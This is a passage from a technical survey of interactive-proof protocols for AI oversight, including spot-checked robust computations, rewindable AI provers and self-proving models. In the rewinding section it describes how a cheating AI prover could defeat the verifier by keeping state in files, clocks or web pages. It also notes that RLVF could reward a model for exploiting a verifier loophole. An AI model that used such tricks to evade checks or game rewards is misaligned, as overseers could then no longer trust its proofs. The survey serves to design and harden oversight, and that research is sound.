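*How to Avoid Debate* quotes UK AISI's alignment team as saying that "in order to be relevant to AI safety, an interactive proof result must relativize". The team calls this a heuristic and limits it to verifiers that rely on something like human judgment. The condition is necessary but not sufficient, since recursive debate relativises and still fails against obfuscated arguments.

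The heuristic applies to a protocol as a whole, but not necessarily to each part. Most oversight tasks mix judgments with formal steps such as running a test or adding up results. The arithmetic method works as well as ever for the formal steps, and Chen, Kalai and Xi make use of this.

A judge that is a trained network is another exception, at least in principle. Anyone with the network's weights can write its verdict as an ordinary but very large calculation. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) cites cryptographic proofs that a network, even a large language model, has computed its output correctly. Such a proof establishes what the network's verdict was, but not that people would agree with it.

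### Computations that depend on every answer

Annalisa Barbara, Alessandro Chiesa and Ziyi Guan proved in 2025 that for some computations with an oracle, no protocol with one prover lets the verifier do much less work than the computation itself. Intuitively, as Chen, Kalai and Xi explain, if the output depends on every oracle answer being right, the verifier has to check them all.

A simplified case shows why. Suppose a program passes only if the client approves all of the million error messages on a checklist. Take any protocol in which an honest prover always convinces the verifier that a passing program passes. If the client would reject exactly one message, a cheating prover can still act as the honest prover would if the client approved them all. Unless the verifier happens to ask the client about that one message, it sees exactly what it would see for a passing program, so it accepts.

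The prover's messages contain no hint about where the bad message is, so a verifier that asks 1,000 of the million questions has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding it. To keep the soundness and completeness errors both at 1/3, the verifier has to ask at least a third of the questions. Adding rounds doesn't help. Limiting the prover's computing power doesn't help either, because cheating this way takes no more computation than answering honestly. In a debate, Bob would tell the verifier which message is bad.

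The published theorem is stronger than this example, in which the client's opinions are chosen to cause trouble. According to Chiesa and colleagues, Barbara's team proved it for an oracle that answers at random, and the theorem covers interactive protocols that are only computationally sound.

### Spot-checking a robust computation

Chen, Kalai and Xi get around the impossibility by restricting the computation to be *ε-robust*, meaning that its output stays the same whenever at most a fraction ε of the oracle's answers are changed. For a checklist with a million questions and ε = 1%, a failing program can appear to pass only if the record of the client's answers contains more than 10,000 errors.

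Sampling easily finds errors that numerous. If more than 1% of the answers are wrong, 300 random checks miss them all with probability below 0.99³⁰⁰, or 4.9%. With 459 checks the probability is under 1%, and with 1,375 it is under one in a million. These numbers don't depend on the length of the checklist. Debate with fixed answers needs only one question to the client, so doing without Bob adds a few hundred questions.

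The verifier must also check that the prover has recorded the right questions. Suppose the checklist is to run the program on many test files and ask whether each message it prints sounds friendly. The program prints "Bad file, try harder", but the prover records "Sorry, this file seems to be empty" and the answer "yes". If the verifier spot-checks this entry, the client will confirm the answer, because the recorded message does sound friendly. So the answers in a record can all be correct and still provide no evidence about the program.

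If no question depends on an earlier answer, the verifier can deal with this by combining two existing tools. One is the ordinary interactive proof for formal computations. The other is the *proof of proximity*, in which the verifier reads only a few entries of a long record. It is sure to reject, up to a small probability, if every record that leads to the claimed output differs from this one in more than a fraction ε of its entries. The protocol then runs as follows:

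1. The prover goes through the checklist and writes the record. In a proof of proximity, it argues that the record leads to "pass". At the end, the verifier names the entries it needs to see.
2. The prover sends the questions and answers in those entries. The verifier puts the same questions to the client and rejects if any answer differs.
3. The prover shows, in an ordinary interactive proof, that these are the questions the checklist asks about this program. That part involves no judgment, so the arithmetic method works.

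The last two steps force the prover to reveal entries of the true record, which the program and the client's opinions determine completely. If the program fails, the true record leads to "fail", and by robustness, every record that differs from it in at most 1% of the entries does too. The proof of proximity therefore fails, and the verifier rejects.

### Questions that depend on earlier answers

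Suppose the client rates 10,000 messages, and these ratings determine which messages go into a second batch. An ordinary interactive proof cannot show that the second batch contains the right messages, because the right selection depends on the client's opinions.

Another proof of proximity would show only that the second batch follows from *some* set of ratings close to the true ratings in the first. Robustness protects the final verdict against a few wrong ratings, but it doesn't protect the choice of later questions. If changing a single rating leads to a different second batch, the prover can choose among thousands of second batches, and it can wait to choose until it knows which entries the verifier wants to see.

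Chen, Kalai and Xi prevent this by making the prover send a *checksum* for each batch at the start. A checksum is a short summary that differs between any two records close to the same true record. To allow for one wrong answer, two numbers are enough, the sum of the answers and the sum after multiplying each answer by its position. For the answers 1, 0, 1, 0, these are 2 and 4. If the prover changes the second answer, they become 3 and 6, and if it changes the fourth, 3 and 8. Only the weighted sum distinguishes these two changes. To allow for 10,000 wrong answers, the prover has to send 20,000 numbers of this kind.

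Each proof of proximity must now also show that the record matches its checksum. Only one record near the truth can match, so the prover can no longer adapt its answers to the verifier's questions. That record may contain some errors, but too few to change the output of a robust computation. The proofs run from the last batch back to the first. The first batch's questions depend only on the program, so an ordinary interactive proof can handle them.

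Checksums can be long. At the length the proof suggests, a checksum for a million questions at ε = 1% is about 80% as long as the questions, and each batch needs its own. The verifier can shorten the checksum by lowering ε to 0.01%, since a computation that tolerates 1% of wrong answers also tolerates 0.01%. The checksum then shrinks to under 1% of the questions' length, but the number of spot checks rises a hundredfold.

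A third protocol uses cryptography to avoid the trade-off. The prover compresses its whole record with a *hash tree* and sends the verifier the resulting short string. It can later reveal any single entry and show that the entry belongs to the string. To change an entry, it would have to find two inputs that the hash function maps to the same output, which is supposedly infeasible in polynomial time. The prover then uses a cryptographic proof system by Joe Kilian to show that it knows a record which fits the string, contains the right questions given the answers, and ends in "pass". The verifier waits until after this proof to pick random entries and ask the client about them. If it named them before the prover sent the string, the prover could put its false answers in other entries.

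The verifier checks 2/ε entries, or 200 when ε = 1%. A record with too many errors passes with probability at most e⁻², or about 14%, plus the tiny chance that the prover breaks the cryptography. The theorem rounds this up to a soundness error of 1/2, and more checks would reduce the error. Soundness is only computational, and it depends on the hash function being as strong as people believe. Guan and colleagues doubt that oversight should depend on such unproven assumptions while AI systems are being used to attack them.

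### When the oracle is a polynomial

The fourth protocol lets the computation depend on every oracle answer. It instead restricts the oracle, which must be a low-degree polynomial over a finite field.

Suppose the oracle squares numbers modulo 101, and the computation queries it on 2, 3 and 4. The prover encodes the queries in a polynomial G(i) = i + 1, so that G(1), G(2) and G(3) are the three queries. It encodes the answers in a second polynomial F, which should satisfy F(i) = G(i)² = i² + 2i + 1 everywhere. The prover commits to both polynomials and proves, again with Kilian's system, that the computation accepts if the queries and answers are those in G and F. The verifier then picks a random number u, asks the prover for G(u) and F(u), and queries the oracle once to check that F(u) = G(u)².

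To pass off the square of 3 as 10 while leaving the other two answers correct, the prover can use F(i) = 6i − 2, which gives 4, 10 and 16. This polynomial agrees with the true one at only two of the 101 possible values of u, namely 1 and 3. At u = 50, for instance, the false polynomial gives 96 and the true one gives 76. One query therefore exposes the wrong answer with probability 99/101, and in a field of realistic size the chance of missing it is negligible.

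This efficiency depends on Chen, Kalai and Xi's assumption that the oracle answers queries at random elements of the field, which are usually points the computation itself would never query. The assumption supplies what was missing when the verifier needed the client's view of a message with a = 5 and b = 7. The result may suit a database, whose entries can be extended to a polynomial. But the extension's value at a random point generally depends on the whole database, so a trusted operator has to compute it. A human judge cannot provide such values at all. Chen, Kalai and Xi present the protocol as a first step towards oracles that a simple machine-learning model could learn, and they leave the larger class open.

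### Four protocols compared

In the table, n is the length of the input, ℓ the number of questions in the whole computation, d the number of batches, and D the length of the longest chain of steps that must run in order. The entries are upper bounds for a fixed soundness error. They leave out constants, logarithmic factors, and any dependence on question length or cryptographic strength.

| Protocol | Soundness | Verifier's time | Oracle queries | Rounds |
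|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust, independent questions | statistical | εℓD + 1/ε + n | 1/ε | D |
| Robust, dependent questions, checksums | statistical | d(εℓD + 1/ε + n) | d/ε | dD |
| Robust, dependent questions, hash tree | computational | 1/ε + n | 1/ε | constant |
| Low-degree oracle | computational | n | 1 | logarithmic |

An honest prover runs in polynomial time in all four, and the completeness error is zero or negligible.

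The protocol in the first row can save a great deal of human labour without saving any computing time. With a million questions, chains of 100 steps and ε = 1%, the term εℓD is also a million. If the verifier lowers ε to 0.01%, εℓD and 1/ε are both 10,000, so it reads far less but has to ask the client thousands of questions instead of hundreds. Of the three protocols for robust computations, only the hash-tree protocol keeps both human labour and computing time low when the tolerance is high.

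All four also assume that the verifier has a description of the procedure but lacks the time to carry it out. Chen, Kalai and Xi list tasks that nobody knows how to carry out as an open problem.

### Are tasks that need human judgment robust?

Chen, Kalai and Xi think it natural to assume that a few mistaken answers would not change the result. Like Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, they see little meaning in a result that so few mistakes would overturn. They add that many tasks could be made robust through redundancy, for example by rephrasing a question or taking the majority answer from several people, but they leave formalising this idea to future work.

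Redundancy protects a result against scattered mistakes, but a dishonest prover can put all its false answers in one place. In the legal contract example, every passage has to be right. If one of 1,000 passages is bad, the prover can hide it with a single false answer, which 300 random checks miss 70% of the time. If the procedure instead asks 101 people about each passage, the prover has to falsify 51 answers to hide the bad one, but those are only about 0.05% of the 101,000 answers. The verifier then needs around 9,000 spot checks to find a false answer with 99% probability, which is more than it would take to ask one person about each of the 1,000 passages.

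Majority votes did help with such contracts in doubly-efficient debate, because the verifier's survey limits how far Alice can shift the probability of any one answer. Spot checks do not limit how far an individual entry can be shifted.

A procedure can also depend on one early judgment. Suppose the first question is whether the program counts as medical software, and the answer determines which of two checklists applies. If the prover lies about this but answers every question on the resulting checklist truthfully, the record contains only one error, however long it is. If the two checklists lead to different verdicts, the computation isn't robust.

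Sampling works better for tasks that count many judgments of equal weight. Suppose a program passes if at least half of 10,000 users find its messages friendly. If only 45% do, the prover must give at least 500 wrong answers, or 5%, to claim that the program passes. Checking 90 answers at random would find at least one of these with 99% probability. Guan and colleagues experimented with a task of this kind, in which a handwritten digit is identified by combining judgments based on many partial views of it, each counted as one vote.

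But if 49.9% of users approve, ten false answers are enough to change the result, and finding one takes thousands of checks. *How to Avoid Debate* requires robustness on every input, so one possible near tie disqualifies the whole procedure, as with the Lipschitz condition. Guan and colleagues define robustness separately for each input, so a vote with a clear margin qualifies, but the verifier then has to know that the margin is clear without counting the votes. It could avoid this problem by requiring the prover to show that at least 55% approve. If fewer than half actually approve, the prover would have to falsify more than 5% of the answers. This makes the protocol less complete, because the verifier will reject programs that 50 to 55% of users like.

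Disagreement among people causes a separate problem, because the protocols treat the oracle as a fixed function and reject at the first mismatch. Suppose an honest prover records the majority opinion on every question, and the person the verifier consults disagrees with the majority 1% of the time. The prover has only a 1% chance of passing 459 checks. The same happens if everyone agrees but the prover predicts their answers with 99% accuracy. In the hash-tree protocol, the verifier could allow some mismatches if the computation is robust enough. With ε = 5%, 1,000 checks and up to 30 permitted mismatches, the chances of rejecting an honest record and of accepting a dishonest one because of sampling both fall below one in 1,000. With ε = 1%, this much disagreement would make honest and dishonest records hard to tell apart.

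For fragile tasks, Chiesa and colleagues replace robustness with trust in whoever answers the questions. The client, or a laboratory that runs tests, attaches a digital signature to each question and answer, which anyone can check but only the signer can produce. The prover collects the signed answers and proves that it has a complete record with valid signatures that ends in "pass". Because this claim is formal, standard cryptographic proofs can establish it even if the result depends on every answer, and the verifier does not have to consult the oracle.

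The method also keeps the record secret, which spot checks cannot do. For example, if a drug company claims that a confidential molecule passes certain tests, a verifier cannot repeat a test without learning what the molecule is. Chiesa and colleagues prove that without signatures, some claims have no zero-knowledge proof, even if the verifier can run for longer than the computation itself. They also prove that adding a second prover, as in debate, does not change this.

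But somebody still has to answer and sign every question. This isn't a problem if a laboratory has already run the tests. If the oracle is the client, however, the client may still have to judge a million error messages, even though the verifier saves time.

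## One untrusted prover that the verifier can rewind

A single prover that keeps the record of a long computation can decide what an entry contains after the verifier asks for it. *How to Avoid Debate* prevents this with checksums or a hash tree. In October 2026, Guan and colleagues proposed another remedy for provers that are AI models. Whoever runs a model can save its state, ask a question, restore the saved state and ask a different question. The model then answers the second question without any trace of the first, so it can't adjust one answer to fit another. Guan and colleagues call a protocol that uses this kind of rewinding a *rewindable interactive proof*.

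### Rewinding in place of a second prover

Take again the false claim that three colours are enough for four points all joined to one another. The verifier picks one of the six lines at random and asks the prover for the colour of one end. It then restores the prover to its state before that question, asks for the colour of the other end, and accepts if the two colours differ.

A prover that remembered the first question would name a different colour. After a restore, its answer can depend only on the point in the question, so it has to answer from a fixed colouring, like the second of two isolated provers. It fails each round with probability at least 1/6, so its chance of passing 76 rounds is below one in a million. Reaching that bound with two isolated provers took 159 rounds, because the verifier also had to check that the provers used the same colouring.

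Formally, the prover is a function from the verifier's messages so far to a reply, and the verifier may evaluate this function on any sequence of messages. Soundness must hold against every such function, so a cheating prover may have unlimited computing power. The definition excludes only provers whose replies after a rewind depend on something the verifier did between the restored state and the rewind. This makes soundness weaker than in an ordinary interactive proof, but a verifier that controls the prover's machine can enforce the restriction. A developer that checks its own model has this control, while a customer who buys answers from another company usually doesn't.

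Guan and colleagues prove that any protocol for several isolated provers also works with a single rewindable prover, at the same soundness error, because the verifier can put each prover's questions to the same model from separate saved states. By Babai, Fortnow and Lund's theorem, a rewindable prover can therefore justify any true claim in NEXP, provided the computation uses no oracle.

Converting in the other direction, from one prover that can be rewound to two isolated provers, weakens the soundness guarantee. The first prover answers all the questions, and the second answers one of them again, chosen at random, to check that the first has not adapted its answers to the other questions. If the original protocol asks 100 questions and has a soundness error of 1/3, the new protocol's soundness error is guaranteed only to be at most 1 − (2/3)/100, or about 0.993. Bringing the error below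 one in a million takes 13 runs with rewinding and about 2,070 with two provers.

### Reading a record that the prover never sends

For computations that consult an oracle, Guan and colleagues combine rewinding with the spot checks of the previous section. In the example of the client's checklist, the protocol runs as follows:

1. The prover works through the checklist and records the result of every step, including the client's answers. It encodes this record and keeps the encoding.
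2. The prover shows that the record is consistent, i.e. that every step follows from the earlier ones if the recorded answers are right, and that the last entry is "pass". It does so in an *interactive oracle proof*, where the prover's messages are very long and the verifier reads only a few positions in each.
3. The verifier picks some of the client's answers at random, recovers each one from the encoding together with its question, and puts the same questions to the client. It rejects if any answer differs.

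The prover never sends the long messages in full. To read one position of a message, the verifier restores the prover to its state just after it settled on that message and asks for that position alone. That state determines the prover's reply for every position, so the message is as fixed as if the prover had written it down. An honest prover can save work by computing only the positions that the verifier requests.

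As in Drucker's debates, the encoding makes small lies easier to detect. An *error-correcting code* spreads each entry over the whole string. For a record of only two numbers, the prover could write down the values of the straight line through them at 101 positions, using remainders modulo 101 as before. Changing either number changes the line, and so changes at least 100 of the 101 values. Guan and colleagues use a more elaborate code that is fast to compute and lets the verifier recover single entries with the prover's help.

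As in the hash-tree protocol, later questions may depend on earlier answers, because the record has to show how each question follows from them.

A false claim can survive in three ways. The proof in step 2 may accept an inconsistent record, with probability at most 1/12. The verifier may recover a wrong entry, also with probability at most 1/12. Or the record may be consistent but contain false answers that the random sample misses. In that case, robustness implies that more than a fraction ε of the answers are false, so (ln 6)/ε samples miss them all with probability at most 1/6. In total, a false claim survives with probability at most 1/3. For ε = 1%, the client has to answer 180 questions.

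### The theorem and its conditions

The main theorem requires that the oracle always give the same answer to the same question, that its questions be short, and that the computation be ε-robust on the input under review. The verifier also has to process the description of the computation once, in advance. Let n be the length of the input, m the length of the output and S the number of steps. Leaving out logarithmic factors in the verifier's costs, the protocol then has these properties:

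- *Completeness error:* 0.
- *Soundness error:* at most 1/3, even against provers of unlimited power.
- *Verifier's time:* proportional to n + m + 1/ε for each input.
- *Oracle queries:* proportional to 1/ε.
- *Honest prover's time:* proportional to n + m + S, plus a term of about 1/ε.
- *Rounds:* proportional to the logarithm of n + m + S.

The one-time preprocessing takes roughly as long as the computation itself, apart from the oracle's work. A verifier that uses a procedure only once therefore saves human judgments but no computing time. Procedures with a short description don't need the preprocessing, but general procedures do, because two procedures that differ in one step can give different results.

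In the two statistically sound protocols of *How to Avoid Debate*, the verifier's time includes the term εℓD, which came to a million in the earlier example with ε = 1%. Rewinding removes this term, leaving 1/ε, or 100. The hash-tree protocol had already removed it, so rewinding saves the verifier little time by comparison. Its advantages over that protocol are a faster prover and soundness that doesn't depend on cryptography. Guan and colleagues cite preprints from October 2026, still under review, that claim an unexpectedly fast algorithm for 3-SAT and an attack on elliptic-curve cryptography derived from it. Hash trees don't use elliptic curves, but such claims show why someone might want to rely on fewer cryptographic assumptions.

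Rewinding does not remove the need for robustness. In the earlier example with one bad error message among a million, the cheating prover's replies are a fixed function of the conversation, so rewinding it reveals no contradiction. The verifier still has to find the bad message.

### Sixty-seven million votes on a handwritten digit

For their first experiment, Guan and colleagues reused the judge from the original debate experiment, a network that guesses a handwritten digit from six bright pixels. Each computation runs the network on many random six-pixel views of one image and accepts a proposed digit if the network guesses that digit for more than half of the views. The number of views ranged from 2⁸ to 2²⁶, and each run had a soundness error of at most 2⁻⁴⁰, or about one in a trillion.

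The table gives medians over 50 images, or slightly fewer at the two largest sizes. Direct evaluation means counting all the votes.

| Views | Verifier's oracle queries | Direct evaluation | Verifier's time, relative to direct | Prover's time, relative to direct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2⁸ (256) | 76 | 0.064 µs | 6,976× | 4,809× |
| 2¹⁶ (65,536) | 76 | 14.9 µs | 46× | 117× |
| 2²² (4.2 million) | 76 | 0.95 ms | 1.17× | 61× |
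| 2²⁴ (16.8 million) | 78 | 3.8 ms | 0.39× | 59× |
| 2²⁶ (67.1 million) | 80 | 15.5 ms | 0.12× | 59× |

The number of queries stays nearly constant because the vote's margin does. In the median case, someone would have to falsify about 31% of the votes to reverse the result. Each random check would then miss the false votes with probability 0.69, so the probability that 77 checks all miss them is below 2⁻⁴¹.

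Verification becomes faster than direct evaluation at about seven million views. This comparison favors direct evaluation, because the network's answers were already in a table and looking up a vote took less than a nanosecond. If every vote needed a run of a large model or a person's judgment, verification would become faster at far fewer views. The prover's roughly 60-fold overhead would also shrink, since most of it is arithmetic on the encoded record.

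Guan and colleagues point out that the verifier could do this task without a prover, by estimating the majority from about as many random views as the protocol uses. If 81% of the views vote for a digit, the majority among 115 random views is wrong with probability below 2⁻⁴⁰. A prover becomes useful when a computation processes the answers further or uses them to choose later questions, and these computations do neither. Guan and colleagues also selected images for which the vote had a clear margin, so the results are little evidence of how often real tasks are robust. The prover was an ordinary program that followed the protocol, so the soundness error was derived from the proof, not measured against attempts to cheat.

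### The price of a hash tree

The second experiment measures how much faster the prover runs when rewinding replaces a hash tree. *Flock* (Bünz, Rothblum and Wang, 2026) describes a system that proves that large batches of hashes were computed correctly. These computations involve no oracle. On one processor core, producing the proof takes less than 250 times as long as computing the hashes. Guan and colleagues kept Flock's interactive oracle proof but removed the hash tree and let the verifier rewind the prover instead. Their prover was 1.8 to 2.1 times as fast as Flock's, taking 10.6 seconds instead of 19.8 on the largest batch.

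Only part of this gain is due to rewinding, which lets the new prover skip hashing its messages and leave parts of them unfinished until the verifier requests them. The new prover also runs at a lower security level. Flock's proofs are non-interactive, so a cheater can keep trying in private until a false proof passes, and Flock is therefore designed so that success takes about 2¹²⁸ attempts. In a live conversation the cheater gets one attempt, so an error of about 2⁻⁴² is enough. An interactive protocol with a hash tree could relax its error in the same way without rewinding.

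Guan and colleagues call Flock a state-of-the-art deployed system, but Ron Rothblum, who worked on both projects, describes it as a research prototype that he doesn't yet recommend for production. Flock also handles only batches of one fixed computation.

### No memory outside the saved state

The theorem assumes that a rewound prover keeps no information from the questions it has already answered. Guan and colleagues stress that soundness fails if a cheating prover can use storage that the verifier doesn't rewind.

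A prover needs very little storage that survives rewinding in order to cheat. In the colouring example, it doesn't have to remember which point the verifier asked about first. If it can read a clock or counter that rewinding doesn't reset, it can answer "red" to the first question and "blue" to the second, and it will pass every round. A random number generator that keeps running can serve as such a counter, so the saved state has to include the generator's state. The prover can safely know that the verifier may rewind it, as long as it can't tell how often this has happened.

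A language model without tools comes close to meeting this condition. *Memory for Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes the activations a model computes while it reads and writes, which usually vanish when it finishes, from its parameters and external stores, which persist. The developer can restore the activations, but must also make sure that training doesn't change the parameters between questions and that no external store records the conversation.

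An agent that runs programs is harder to rewind. A model acting as the prover in this protocol would probably need to run them, because it has to encode a record of millions of entries. *DeltaBox* (2026) notes that an agent's working environment includes both its files and the memory of its running programs, and that some existing systems undo changes only to the files. *Safe to Resume?* (2026) examines 12 systems for saving and restoring agents, some of which restore the conversation and the agent's own memory but not its workspace. Under such a system, a prover could write the first question to a file and read it after the restore.

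The verifier can't rewind people or websites. The theorem treats the oracle as a fixed function, but a client whom the prover consults during the questioning may remember the conversation and mention it after the verifier rewinds the prover. A web page that the prover can edit can preserve information in the same way. The developer can reduce this danger by cutting off the prover's access to people and the internet once it has finished the record, since an honest prover doesn't need them to encode the record or read out positions. If the verifier repeats the whole protocol to lower the error, the prover may need the oracle again, so choosing stricter parameters for a single run is safer, as in the experiment with digits.

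The theorem also leaves out the time needed to save and restore the prover. In that experiment the verifier restores the prover before reading each of 64 blocks of the encoded record. *DeltaBox* reports that restoring a common type of file-system snapshot, which doesn't include the memory of running programs, takes 10 milliseconds to 1 second. At 10 milliseconds each, 64 restores one after another would take 0.64 seconds, over 300 times the verifier's computing time on the largest task and about 40 times as long as counting the votes directly. That would cancel the time saved when the oracle is fast, but it would hardly matter if the alternative were to ask people millions of questions.

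## A fixed verifier and a prover trained to convince it

Protocols like these prescribe what an honest prover should send, but a neural network first has to learn to send it. *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues, 2024) studies how to train such a prover while the verifier stays fixed. The prover, called a *self-proving model*, receives a question, gives an answer, and then replies to whatever the verifier asks about that answer. The verifier is an ordinary algorithm that someone writes by hand and proves sound before training. Hammond and Adam-Day instead let the verifier learn its questions.

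### Worst-case soundness and average completeness

Let F(x) be the correct answer to question x. Completeness now means that, for every x, some honest prover makes the verifier V accept F(x) with probability 1. Soundness means that, for every x, no prover can make V accept any other answer with probability above s. This soundness is statistical and holds even if the prover knows V's code.

Neither condition is specifically about the trained model. Amit and colleagues measure the model by its *Verifiability*, the probability that, given a question x drawn from a given distribution, it produces an answer and convinces V that the answer is correct. A model is *β-self-proving* if its Verifiability is at least β.

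High Verifiability implies high accuracy. If the model is right with probability a, V accepts its answers with probability at most a + (1 − a)s, so a Verifiability of β requires a to be at least (β − s)/(1 − s). Amit and colleagues use the simpler bound β − s, which guarantees that at least 89% of the answers are right when β is 90% and s is 1%. High accuracy does not imply high Verifiability, because a model can always be right without being able to prove its answers to V.

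A sound verifier also lets the user check a particular answer, as Paradise explains in *Self-Proving Models* (2026), a lecture on the method.

This division of guarantees suits safety because bad training can reduce only completeness. If training fails, somebody tampers with the model, or users ask unfamiliar questions, V may reject more answers, but its chance of accepting a false one stays at most s. After a rejection, the user can ask again or try another model, whereas a false acceptance may do harm before anyone notices. The reverse arrangement would guarantee that V accepts true answers, but whether it also accepts false ones would depend on training.

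The division also fits what people can measure. Verifiability is an average, so a developer can estimate it by running V on random questions without knowing the right answers. Random tests cannot establish soundness, but a mathematician can prove it for a hand-written algorithm.

Retrying is safe only if s is small. If s is 1/3 and the model gives ten wrong answers in a row, the probability that V accepts at least one can be as high as 98%. If s is 2⁻²³, it is at most about one in 840,000. A model with a high average success rate can still fail on the few questions that matter most, and it may withhold a proof that it could give.

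### Imitating proofs or learning from verdicts

In *transcript learning*, the model learns to reproduce the prover's side of conversations that ended in acceptance. Let α₁, …, αₖ be the probabilities it gives to the honest prover's successive *tokens*, the units of text it writes. With θ for the model's parameters and λ for the step size, each transcript changes the model by

θ ← θ + λ (α₁α₂…αₖ) (∇log α₁ + … + ∇log αₖ).

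The product is the probability that the model gives all the honest replies. On average, the step follows the gradient of the *agreement* A(θ), the probability that the model's replies match the honest ones when V asks the same questions. Since V accepts whenever the replies match, Verifiability is at least A(θ).

If an efficient honest prover exists, the developer can run it to collect transcripts. Otherwise, the developer may be able to work backwards from the proof. Suppose the model has to supply primes p and the factors of p − 1. Factoring p − 1 is hard for large numbers, but the developer can choose the factors first, multiply them, and check whether adding 1 gives a prime. For example, 2 × 3 × 5 = 30, and 31 is prime, so the developer adds 31 and the factors of 30 to the training set. But 2 × 7 = 14, and 15 is not prime, so the developer discards that example. Amit and colleagues warn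 that a model trained this way may learn patterns in how the generator builds its examples instead of a general skill.

*Reinforcement learning from verifier feedback* (RLVF) needs neither an honest prover nor correct answers. The model answers a question, the learning program plays V, and the parameters move towards the model's own replies if V accepts:

θ ← θ + λ (∇log α₁ + … + ∇log αₖ).

When V rejects, the model's parameters don't change. On average, the update follows the gradient of Verifiability itself. But V gives only one bit of feedback, at the end of the conversation, so a model that almost never convinces V learns almost nothing. Amit and colleagues therefore train with transcript learning first, then with RLVF.

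RLVF also trains the model on conversations it produces itself. In multi-round transcript learning, a model that departs from the honest replies may face questions that no transcript contains. *Verify to Amplify* (2026) proves a related result for learned verifiers. Copying a perfect verifier's transcripts can fail if the system under review changes its reasoning in response to feedback, while a learner that takes part in the interaction succeeds.

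According to Amit and colleagues, reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, a common way to train large language models, implements RLVF with an added term that limits how far the model drifts. Paradise's lecture lists this as an adoption of RLVF, but adds "sort of". The qualification is reasonable because a reward that compares answers with stored solutions works during training, but doesn't give a user any proof of the answer to a new question.

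### What the convergence theorem assumes

Amit and colleagues prove that transcript learning succeeds under four assumptions:

- A(θ) is concave, so that it has no false peaks where training could get stuck.
- The gradient of each token's log-probability has length at most L.
- Some parameters within distance B of zero achieve an agreement of at least 1 − ε/2.
- The prover sends at most C tokens.

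Training starts with all parameters at zero and outputs their average over all steps. After at least 4C²B²L²/ε² transcripts, this average has an expected Verifiability of at least 1 − ε. If C is 10, BL is 10 and ε is 0.1, the theorem requires four million transcripts. Halving the length of the proof reduces this to one million.

Taken literally, the concavity assumption forces agreement to be constant, which leaves nothing to learn. Agreement is a probability, so it can't be negative, but a non-constant concave function of unrestricted parameters must eventually fall below zero. For instance, if agreement rose from 0.2 to 0.9 as one parameter went from 0 to 1, it would have to be negative at −0.3. The theorem can be repaired by requiring concavity only within distance B of zero and moving the parameters back whenever a step takes them outside. The standard analysis then gives the same bound.

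Even the repaired assumption does not describe a network at the start of training. If the honest prover sends nine tokens and the network guesses each from about 210 possibilities, the product in the update is around 10⁻²¹, so the parameters barely move. A concave function that starts that flat could not rise to nearly 1 within any realistic distance. Amit and colleagues acknowledge that concavity does not hold for deep networks in general and offer the theorem as a way to understand the method.

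The assumption about agreement also requires nearly unique proofs. If the source of transcripts picks between two valid proofs for each question with equal probability, no model can reach agreement above 1/2, even if V accepts everything the model sends. The informal version of the theorem requires only parameters with high Verifiability, which is not enough to prove the theorem. For RLVF, Amit and colleagues leave convergence to future work.

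### Proving a greatest common divisor

The experiment uses the greatest common divisor (GCD), the largest number that divides two numbers without a remainder. For inputs m and n, the model sends its answer y and two integers a and b. V accepts if am + bn = y and y divides both m and n.

For the inputs 212 and 159, the model answers 53 and sends the coefficients 1 and −1. V calculates 1 × 212 − 1 × 159 = 53, finds that 212 = 4 × 53 and 159 = 3 × 53, and accepts. If the model claimed 51, the division check would fail because 159 is not a multiple of 51. If it claimed 1, the division check would pass, but the sum check would fail for every choice of a and b, because both inputs are multiples of 53 and so the sum is too. In general, the sum check passes only if y is a multiple of the GCD, and the division check passes only if y is a common divisor, so no wrong positive answer can pass both.

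However, the published description doesn't require y to be positive. The model writes a sign before every number, so it could answer −53, send −1 and 1, and pass both checks. Checking that y is positive would fix this, and the reported scores are meant to count only correct answers. But soundness depends on someone designing the verifier correctly, and RLVF would reward a model for finding a gap like this one.

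Amit and colleagues trained a small language model with 6.3 million parameters on pairs of numbers up to 10,000 and tested it on 1,000 new pairs:

| Training | Correct answers | Verifiability |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | – |
| Transcript learning | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| Transcript learning, then RLVF | 98.9% | 78.3% |
| Annotated transcript learning | 98.6% | 96.0% |

After plain transcript learning, V rejected 39.7% of the answers, though about 97% of the rejected answers were right. The model could usually find the GCD but often failed to find a and b. The choice of base may have contributed to this. Amit and colleagues wrote the numbers in base 210 because earlier work had found that networks learn the GCD faster in a base with many prime factors. In base 210, the last digit alone shows whether 2, 3, 5 or 7 divides a number, which helps much more with finding the GCD than with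 finding a and b.

The size of the gain from RLVF is unclear. The table implies a rise from 60.3% to 78.3%, the text reports a rise from 40% to 79.3%, and a graph starts at 48%. The RLVF run took more than a month on one GPU, whereas each run with annotated transcripts took about 75 minutes.

An annotated transcript includes steps of the calculation that leads to the proof. For 46 and 39, Euclid's ancient algorithm, extended to keep track of a and b, goes as follows:

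- 7 = 46 − 39
- 4 = 39 − 5 × 7 = −5 × 46 + 6 × 39
- 3 = 7 − 4 = 6 × 46 − 7 × 39
- 1 = 4 − 3 = −11 × 46 + 13 × 39

The model first outputs the answer 1, then writes out some of the steps, and finally outputs −11 and 13. A simple program removes the steps, so V receives only the answer and the last two numbers. Annotation makes the proof easier to learn without changing V's work or soundness.

The annotations stopped after a fixed number of steps, but every model proved answers for some pairs that need more, so the models did more than reproduce the steps shown in the annotations.

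Euclid's algorithm already proves every answer, so the experiment tests the training methods but does not show that they are needed. The methods also allow for verifiers that ask questions, but in the experiment the prover sends a single message and the verifier asks nothing.

### Longer proofs, programs, and tasks without a verifier

*Interactive Proofs as a Unified Framework for Evaluating and Leveraging Verifiable Proof* tests language-model agents with real interaction. In one task, the agent has to add up a quantity over at least 2²⁸⁸ settings of yes-or-no variables. There are too many settings to list, but the agent can exploit the fact that the quantity is a product of small tables that each depend on only a few variables. The verifier checks the total by the same method as in the earlier "a or b" example, but calculates modulo 2⁶¹ − 1 instead of 101. With 288 variables and formulas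 of degree at most 10, the verifier would accept a false total with probability at most about 10⁻¹⁵.

Amit and colleagues also count models that write proofs for Lean or Coq as self-proving. Lean and Coq are programs that check formal mathematics. For software, *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026) trains models against program verifiers. The model submits a program with notes that help prove it correct. The verifier turns the program, the notes and the specification into logical conditions, which an automatic solver tries to prove.

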